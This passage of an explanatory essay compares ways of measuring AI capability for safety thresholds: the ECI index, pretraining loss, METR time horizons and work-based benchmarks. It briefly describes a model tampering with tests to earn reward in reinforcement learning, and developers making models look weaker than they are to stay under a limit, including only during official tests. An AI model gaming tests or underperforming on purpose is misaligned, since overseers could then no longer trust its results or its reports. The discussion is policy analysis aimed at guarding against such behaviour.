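The single ability score in the ECI model is also an assumption, and Ho and colleagues call it over-simplified. As with Spearman's schoolchildren, the evidence for it is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. In *Observational Scaling Laws*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that the best weighted combination of benchmark scores captured nearly 80% of the variation between publicly available models, and three combinations together captured about 97%. In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and preferred three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) to one.

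These figures somewhat overstate how much a single factor explains. A bigger training budget improves nearly everything at once, and scores in a sample that runs from weak models to strong ones will correlate strongly for that reason alone. Height, vocabulary and grip strength would likewise correlate almost perfectly in a group of toddlers and adults, but not among adults alone. A safety threshold usually has to separate a new frontier model from others almost as strong, and the general factor probably explains less of the variation among such models. The remaining fifth of the overall variation also matters a good deal if it includes an unusual talent for virology.

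Uncertainty in the scores also makes a threshold hard to apply. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 149.9, with a confidence interval from 146.6 to 152.6, so a regulator with a limit of 150 could not have said whether the model was above it. Ho and colleagues add that developers can tune a model to particular benchmarks without improving it generally, that benchmarks seldom capture the messiness of real work, and that scores vary with how the tester runs the model.

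This kind of index is better at showing changes in the rate of progress. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of that rate within two to three months. In real data, Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, around the time OpenAI and others introduced reasoning models.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), argues that this was really a change at OpenAI, which led the field at the time. Progress in Anthropic's models did not accelerate until late 2025, when its rate also roughly doubled, and the blogger suggests that Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning later. Anthropic's threshold for automated R&D depends on the cause of the speedup, since a doubled pace counts only if automation plausibly accounts for much of it. The index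 can show that the pace has doubled, but finding the cause requires evidence from inside the company.

According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes on the institute, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which runs on Epoch AI's software and adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection. Few models have results on both the internal and the public tests, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. According to another page of the notes, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the method entered Anthropic's safety evaluations with those for Claude Mythos Preview.

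### Test batteries modelled on human psychology

ECI sets the weight of each benchmark statistically. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) instead starts from a prior account of what intelligence consists of. It defines AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in mental range and skill, and takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by analysing human test results. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities beneath it and many narrow skills beneath those.

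The battery covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing new long-term memories, retrieving them accurately, vision, hearing, and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5, the latest model in the paper, scored 57%. GPT-4 scored 4 out of 10 points in mathematics and 0 in on-the-spot reasoning, while GPT-5 scored 10 and 7. Both models scored 0 for storing long-term memories because neither could learn something in one conversation and remember it in the next.

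This profile is more informative than the total. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be crippled by amnesia, and they compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. They also point out that developers can disguise a gap. A model with a very large working memory can seem to remember a whole project by keeping it all in view, but it loses everything when the session ends. An ECI score would still rise if this workaround improved benchmark results.

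The equal weights have no deep justification. A policy based on the total would treat two extra points for hearing the same as two extra points for reasoning, though few threat models depend on hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer the total as a measure of danger. They define several hazards separately, including an AI that could engineer a pandemic and one that could sustain itself without human help. A system might meet either definition well before it scored 100%.

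One attraction of the human standard for policymakers is that 100% marks a recognisable level, that of a well-educated adult. The scale measures how far a model is below that level, but it ends at 100%, so it cannot measure how far a model has gone past it. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025, so the battery could not register any later progress in that subject.

### How to calculate pretraining loss

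Pretraining loss requires no exam questions. The tester takes text that the model has not seen, hides each token in turn, and records the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate": the tester gives the model the first three words and looks up its probability for the fourth. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

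$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th. Suppose a passage has four words, each a single token, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30. They add up to 4.61, so the loss is 1.15. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

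Perplexity is the same quantity in another form:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

The perplexity here is e^1.15, or 3.16. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 3.16 equally likely words. Because the logarithm of perplexity is the loss, some writers call the loss "log-perplexity".

The measure is closely related to compression, because a compression program can store a word in fewer bits if its model gives that word a higher probability. The four words above take about 6.6 bits in total, and a better predictor would need fewer. To predict the next line of a proof or a computer program very well, a model has to learn something about mathematics or about what the program does, so many researchers treat prediction as a rough measure of general intelligence.

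Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested the link by training models of different sizes on different amounts of data from the same collection. Models with equal loss performed about equally on other tasks, whatever their size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a particular value. These results are encouraging for keying policy to loss, but the models all shared the same data, design and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and differed only in pretraining.

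Small changes in loss can be important. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's analysis, gives losses on OpenAI's test data of about 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.876 for GPT-4.5. These correspond to typical probabilities of 40.5% and 41.6% for the right token. The difference compounds across tokens, so GPT-4.5 would give the actual text of a 1,000-token file a probability more than a trillion times higher than GPT-4o would.

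### OpenAI proposes common limits

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist made the case for using this measure across the industry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a huge body of data. Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, although this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's progress. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone.

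*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) is an analysis for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It examines a published curve of the loss of 13 models on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. From 2022 until early 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The faster pace greatly shortens lead time. If developers had set a limit 0.05 below the loss of the best current model, they would have taken over two years to reach it at the earlier pace and less than four months at the later one.

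Observers disagree about what caused the change. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test data are limited. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's later suggestion that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could explain why OpenAI's loss breaks from its earlier trend while capability indices do not. Loss is an average over single tokens, but a reasoning model may write thousands of them before it answers.

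Pachocki also acknowledged four weaknesses in the proposal. One is that developers' figures are hard to compare, partly because they use different tokenizers. Suppose one model treats "chocolate" as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.39. Another model splits the word into "choc", with a probability of 0.25, and "olate", which it then predicts with certainty. Both models gave the whole word the same probability, but the second model's average loss per token is 0.69. Testers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters rather than tokens.

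Differences in training data are harder to correct for. A model that has read more code will predict code better without necessarily being more capable in general. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared six years of training methods using ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of loss. Ord made a similar criticism of OpenAI's curve, since recent models train more heavily on code. Some evidence suggests the problem is manageable. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured perplexity on web text, code and miscellaneous material for 19 open-weight reasoning models, and the three measures correlated strongly.

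Another of Pachocki's weaknesses is that a loss figure isn't tied to any test that would tell a developer what to do. Nobody can say, for example, that a model becomes able to design a pathogen at a loss of 0.85. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, either. Even a perfect reader couldn't predict some text, such as which of several possible names a programmer gave a variable. Near the lowest possible loss, a tiny fall might represent a large gain in ability.

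The remaining weakness is that loss doesn't measure any progress made after pretraining. As Mowshowitz points out, the curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its co-founder, made a broader proposal on 30 November, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). They proposed that labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested Pachocki's perplexity as the measure, and said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

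Perplexity is an odd choice for that purpose, because it has no useful human baseline. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people predicted text worse than even quite small models of the time. By this measure, models overtook people years ago, when they were still bad at almost everything else. A perplexity limit can restrict how far new models improve on old ones, but relating that limit to human ability requires another test.

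### Gaming and unused progress

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2 December 2026) examines a simple version of the proposal, in which developers stop training models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. Its authors write for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and wants it to slow down. They concluded that the limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing progress.

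Larsen and colleagues worry first that developers could game the measurement. A developer who wants to stay under a capability ceiling has a reason to make its model look weak, which is usually easier than making it look strong. They imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite.

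A less obvious version would also work. If a model gave a probability of one in a million to one token in every hundred, those tokens alone would contribute about 0.138 to its loss, almost as much as a year's improvement at OpenAI's 2026 pace. Auditors could look for such tricks in the training programs and data, and could retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden ability. But some cases would be unclear, because a developer might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to use an unusual tokenizer, and either choice could spoil the comparison.

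Larsen and colleagues are also concerned about an "overhang", a stock of progress that developers have made but not yet used. Suppose a limit holds for a year, during which researchers discover methods that would have reduced loss by 0.15. Developers are not allowed to use these methods in a large training run, but they can keep them. When the limit rises or one company breaks it, a single run could deliver most of the year's progress, and safety staff would have much less time to react than if it had arrived gradually. Somebody could also leak or steal the methods in the meantime.

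This is a serious objection, but it applies to nearly every way of slowing AI. If companies move computers from AI research to other work, they can move them back, and if they delay releases, they build up models that nobody outside the company has used. Larsen and colleagues point out that the overhang makes a limit harmful overall only if faster progress later does more harm than the delay did good. Society might also keep the limit or raise it slowly. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict progress on pretraining algorithms as well, which would shrink the overhang but would require someone to supervise research ideas as well as training runs.

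They are less troubled by the other weaknesses Pachocki listed. They think a competent third party could build a shared test set fairly easily. They also see little need to know exactly at what loss models become dangerous, because they believe developers should slow down now. That reply will satisfy only people who already share the belief. A government that wants to act at the right moment still has to choose a threshold, and loss gives it very little help in doing so.

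Ivanov's data allow a rough estimate of how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. At a fixed perplexity, the downloadable models in the sample still gained 6.9 ECI points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models. About 52% of the progress therefore came from something other than better pretraining, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. On this estimate, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The estimate may not apply to the leading companies, whose methods are secret. It also describes a period without any limit, and under a limit companies would presumably work harder on everything besides pretraining.

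### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve. Anthropic measures loss with its own code, as oaoage explains, so readers can compare the slope of its curve with OpenAI's but not the loss values. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. However, Kaplan found three faults with loss as the basis for a limit.

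The most important limitation of loss is that it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of ECI. The table below adds Epoch AI's public scores for the same models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Public ECI, with confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
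| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Similar for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Similar for all three Sonnets | 133 | 134.1 (129.0–139.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Similar for all three Sonnets | 140 | 141.6 (138.1–143.5) |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical loss, yet the strongest scores 22 points above the weakest on Anthropic's index. That gap is larger than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the public index. o1 and o3 are reasoning models, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 more pretraining, which lowered its loss, but it scored 12 points below o3.

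If developers had agreed in early 2025 not to go below a loss of 0.89, GPT-4.5 (0.876) would have broken the agreement, but o3 (0.902) would have been allowed even though it was much more capable. A limit of 140 on Anthropic's index would instead have stopped o1 and o3 and allowed GPT-4.5. The public scores support Kaplan here, since the confidence intervals for o3 and GPT-4.5 do not overlap. The evidence from the Claude models is a little weaker, because the gap between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet is well within the margin of error.

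The OpenAI examples do come from an unusual period. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the company's pretraining hardly improved by this measure, and reinforcement learning was new enough to produce large gains quickly. Loss has been falling fast since early 2026, so a limit on it would now restrict a kind of progress that is happening. Larsen and colleagues would add that a limit is incomplete if it misses half of what matters, but that this is no reason to go without one.

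Kaplan's second objection is also about gaming. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange, gives his argument that a developer could change its training methods to make the loss figure worse without weakening the model, and that this would cost almost nothing. The objection is stronger against loss than against a benchmark index. Customers never see a model's loss, so they would not notice if a developer had deliberately made it worse. A company that held down its benchmark results by weakening the model would lose customers, and one that held them down only during official tests would risk being caught when outsiders ran the same tests on the product.

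The other objection is that developers who could not improve pretraining would put more computers and researchers into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in artificial environments, and a badly designed one may reward the wrong thing. For example, if a coding exercise checks only whether the tests pass, a model that tampers with the tests earns the same reward as one that fixes the program. Anthropic has thousands of these environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A limit on loss might therefore slow the growth of general intelligence but make the models that companies build less trustworthy.

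Nobody has tried such a limit, so the size of this shift is unknown. Developers already had strong reasons to invest in reinforcement learning, and a ban on better pretraining might not strengthen them much. But Larsen and colleagues think reinforcement learning alone could plausibly turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, a limit only on loss could fail to stop AI from improving itself without human oversight, which both companies want to prevent.

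Kaplan proposed tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, alongside loss. 凤凰网 adds that these metrics would fit a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company wait for a time after training a frontier model before using it internally to develop stronger AI.

Overall capability, the first item on the list, is another measure of general intelligence, so part of the dispute is about when to measure it. A developer can forecast loss before a large training run and watch it during the run, which leaves time to stop. A capabilities index reflects the effects of reinforcement learning and comes much closer to measuring what people will use, but a developer can calculate it only once there is a working model to test. By then the developer has spent the money and has a strong incentive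 to carry on.

Outsiders would struggle to verify either company's figures. OpenAI tested its models on its own code, and most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are internal. Anthropic's scores for the seven models in the table are all within about two points of Epoch AI's. This is reassuring, but the two sets of scores aren't fully independent because Anthropic's index draws on Epoch AI's public data. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's losses even partially without access to the models and the private code.

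## Measuring usefulness by the tasks AI completes

A manager cannot tell from an ECI score of 150 which jobs to give a model. METR, the non-profit that analysed OpenAI's loss curve, measures ability in a more familiar unit, hours of skilled human work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it finishes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The resulting chart has been influential. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites a Google DeepMind engineer who thought the chart first persuaded many people to take AI seriously. Other tests use tasks closer to paid work and have professionals judge the model's output.

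### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the method, which starts by timing people. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can, and defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

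The version of the task suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that about four people typically attempt each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get enough valid times and used an expert's estimate instead.

METR then gives the model the same instructions, along with software that lets it use tools, and runs it six times on each task. A program scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The last step is to fit a logistic curve, the same S-shape that Epoch AI uses for ECI, to the model's successes and failures:

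$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta \log_2\frac{h}{t}$$

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, p is the model's chance of completing it, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by e^β, where β is the slope.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 halvings below 16 hours, or about 3.2 hours. With the same 50% horizon but a flatter slope of 0.4, the 80% horizon would be under an hour and a half.

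| Human time for the task | Chance of success, slope 0.6 | Chance of success, slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 83% |
| 2 hours | 86% | 77% |
| 8 hours | 65% | 60% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 23% | 31% |

Real models can be closer to the flatter curve. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds 50% of the time on tasks about 12 hours long and 80% of the time on tasks 1 hour 10 minutes long, which implies a slope of about 0.41.

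The measure describes the difficulty of the task, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work on its own. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. A tester can't make a long task by stringing short ones together. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another problem.

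### Why 80% matters more to a user

Somebody who gives the model in the example a series of 16-hour tasks should expect half of them to fail, and may not know which half. The 80% figure is a better guide to what that person can safely hand over. A commenter on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* suggests that users need a higher chance of success when results are hard to verify or failure would do serious harm. Programmers can limit both problems by running tests and restoring an earlier version of the code. A commander who uses AI to plan a military operation can't easily test the plan beforehand or undo the operation if it fails.

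Many users would want a success rate above 80%. The curve in the example puts the 99% horizon at just under five minutes, but that estimate is unreliable. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

A model with a 50% success rate may succeed every time at some tasks and fail every time at others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks suit the model can therefore get a success rate well above the average. Retrying after a failure helps only on tasks where results are mixed.

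The success rate a safety framework should use depends on how the AI will be used. A company that plans to let AI run its security systems should look at a success rate of 80% or higher. A much lower rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly at little cost and see immediately whether an attempt has worked. A threshold based on 80% success would come too late for that threat.

### The trend since 2019

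*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of about two seconds for GPT-2, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and three hours for GPT-5. METR's original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* gives a recent doubling time of about three and a half months on the January 2026 set of tasks.

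The doubling rate affects how long developers have to prepare for a threshold. If the threshold is 40 hours, a normal working week, and the best model is at 16 hours, developers would reach it in about nine months at one doubling every seven months. At one doubling every four months, they would reach it in just over five months, which is too soon if the required security takes six months to install.

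Even METR's own staff have underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this forecast already looked much too conservative, because in February METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours. Cotra did not take that estimate literally, because its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

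The intervals are wide because METR is running out of tasks that the best models fail. To estimate a model's time horizon, it needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot. Its January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to about eight hours or about 20. Adding long tasks is expensive because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. Timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR would have to find someone with the right skills who could spare a month.

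METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added it to the chart in May, with an estimate of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of the interval is 2.7 doublings above the bottom, or nearly eleven months of progress at one doubling every four months. A 40-hour limit would have fallen inside that interval. METR now warns on the chart's page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

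The 80% horizon is more reliable here because it depends on shorter tasks, and METR has more of those. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the 50% estimate rose by more than 80%, from 6.6 hours to 12, but the 80% estimate rose by only about a quarter, from 55 minutes to 70. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* took this as a sign that noise had inflated the better-known 50% estimate.

METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR found that some abilities were still growing exponentially,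 but that models were weaker at work requiring judgment than at coding. For example, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How far to trust the hours

Independent reanalysis supports METR's trend more than its individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The available data also could not rule out that METR's stronger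 contractors attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time as well.

Multiplying the horizon by the same factor does not always reflect the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI and compared this with how long it takes humans. Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises much the same objection about units as Brock and applies it to every measure of AI capability.

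For a threshold, errors in the measured length of tasks AI can complete matter more than errors in how fast that length is growing. If a regulator sets a threshold of 40 hours, plausible changes in how METR times people could halve or double the measurement compared against it. This is less of a problem for forecasters, who mainly need the growth rate, which is fairly reliable.

### Measures closer to paid work

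OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025 to test models on professional work. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering, in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared a model's version with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. In the first results, on a subset of 220 tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

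The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval. It consists of 240 complete freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. Freelancers had already been paid to do these projects, which took them about 29 hours each on average. Human evaluators compared the AI's files with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept them. The best agent in the first results, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

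Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built FrontierCode to test whether the person in charge of a software project would merge an AI's change, that is, accept it into the code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which had 150 tasks. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks for their own code, spending over 40 hours on each, and specified which faults would make them refuse a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero, and the others earn points for correctness, good tests, style and staying within the task's scope.

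Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, uses 55% more code projects and 43% more criteria that can block a change. It deliberately gives models incomplete instructions. For example, a prompt may point out a bug in one part of a program when a similar part has the same bug, and a thorough programmer would fix both.

The stricter test separated the models much more clearly. Claude Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3, a Chinese model, by 54.6% to 44.2% on version 1.1 and by 45.5% to 17.7% on version 2.0. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, the highest score in its comparison. The share of changes that a maintainer would merge is probably somewhat higher than these scores, because an acceptable change can still lose points for lesser faults.

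### Why the measures disagree

The best agent passed 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index, while the best model matched or beat experts in 47.6% of comparisons on GDPval. The results were only about a month apart, so AI progress cannot explain the gap. The two tests use different kinds of tasks. A GDPval task comes with full instructions and the necessary background documents, and usually ends in one or two files. A freelance project on the Remote Labor Index may require many files that must fit together, often including video or 3D designs, and the client pays for the whole project or not at all.

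METR's original tasks are even tidier, because a program must be able to score them. They also assume no prior knowledge of the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in two hours. An employee who knows the code might need much less time. Lee points out that in real workplaces, tasks depend on one another, goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

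Automatic grading makes AI models look more capable than they are. METR found that models performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program did the scoring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a study of SWE-bench, a popular benchmark in which models repair bugs from real software projects. The study found that maintainers would not have merged many of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), an unsigned summary, puts the share they rejected at half. The rejected code often worked, but it was poorly written or ignored the project's conventions.

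A model can also be good on average without being reliable. It could win eight GDPval comparisons out of ten and invent a court case in each of the other two. It would score 80%, but no law firm could use it without checking every citation. GDPval's headline figure measures how often graders prefer the model's work, not how bad the rest of it is. FrontierCode penalises serious faults more heavily, because a single one cancels everything the model did well.

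Data from inside AI companies suggest that the gap between tests and real work is large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success on work inside OpenAI and Google with those METR's trend predicts for the same models. The predictions were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap at OpenAI also grew between June and October, because its internal horizon lengthened much more slowly than the trend implied.

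Those ratios probably overstate the error in METR's measurements. METR had not measured these models, so Naam relied on estimates that convert ECI scores into time horizons. Those estimates extend well past 16 hours, the point at which METR considers its own results unreliable. Unlike METR, the companies also did not time people on a fixed set of tasks. Still, a discrepancy of more than thirtyfold is hard to explain by differences in method alone. A policymaker should not assume that a model with a 40-hour horizon can replace an employee for a week.

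### Is time horizon really a measure of intelligence?

A more basic objection is that time horizons and ECI may measure much the same thing, since one can be calculated from the other. To isolate the effect of length, METR would have to vary only the length of its tasks. But its short tasks include looking up a fact, while one of its eight-hour tasks is to speed up a financial program by writing specialised code for graphics chips. A person needs more knowledge and better problem-solving for the long task, as well as more patience. A model could therefore extend its horizon by learning more about graphics chips, without getting better at sticking with a long task.

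METR's own explanation of the trend supports this. METR attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with stronger logical reasoning and tool use. Reasoning would count as general intelligence on almost any definition, but the ability to recover from mistakes is at least partly persistence.

Time horizon is also mathematically similar to ECI. Nguyen and Fithian treat it as a form of item response theory, the statistical method behind ECI. The main difference is that METR needs a human completion time for every task, which gives it a unit people understand but narrows the set of tasks it can use. Time horizon thus measures ability in one area of work, in hours. It is closer to usefulness than an exam score is, but METR measures it in a laboratory rather than by the work a model saves people.

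Still, Nguyen and Fithian found that across the whole set of tasks, human time was a good guide to how hard a task was for AI. A measure that mixes skills can also be what a policy needs, since a real job requires knowledge, reasoning and persistence together. But the mixture makes changes hard to interpret. If a model's horizon doubles, a regulator worried about AI that works unsupervised can't tell from the horizon alone whether the model has become more persistent or has only learned more programming.

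Some people think general intelligence is what makes AI dangerous, and hope to make it safer by training models to be skilled at tasks without being generally intelligent. Such a model would be excellent at common software jobs and poor at anything new. If they are right, a limit on time horizon would restrict the safer design, whereas a limit on general intelligence would encourage it.

Some evidence suggests that ability can be this uneven. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and its November update found models much better at coding than at exercising judgment. But the different abilities also seem to grow together. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, and found different horizons but similar exponential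 trends, although the data were less reliable than for software.

The argument's bigger weakness is that it treats software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as safe work. An AI would need these skills to automate AI research or break into a computer network. A model that was brilliant at them and hopeless at everything else would still be close to two of the thresholds that developers worry about most, so its lack of intelligence would not be reassuring in the way it might be for a bookkeeping model.

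### Cost, checking and adoption

An AI system may be able to complete a task but cost too much to be worth using. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. They are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. A risk threshold based on what robots can do would therefore be met decades before one based on what they can do at a competitive price.

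Language models are much cheaper to run, but their prices vary, and time horizon doesn't account for them. Cognition plots each model's FrontierCode score against its average cost per attempt, so buyers can see when a slightly weaker model is better value. This would also help regulators, because an attack that costs $10 to try is a different problem from one that costs $100,000.

Checking takes time as well. Suppose a person would need T hours to do a task, the model succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes c hours. If the check catches every failure and the person then does the whole task again, the average time is c + (1 − p)T. Using the model saves time only if

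$$c < pT$$

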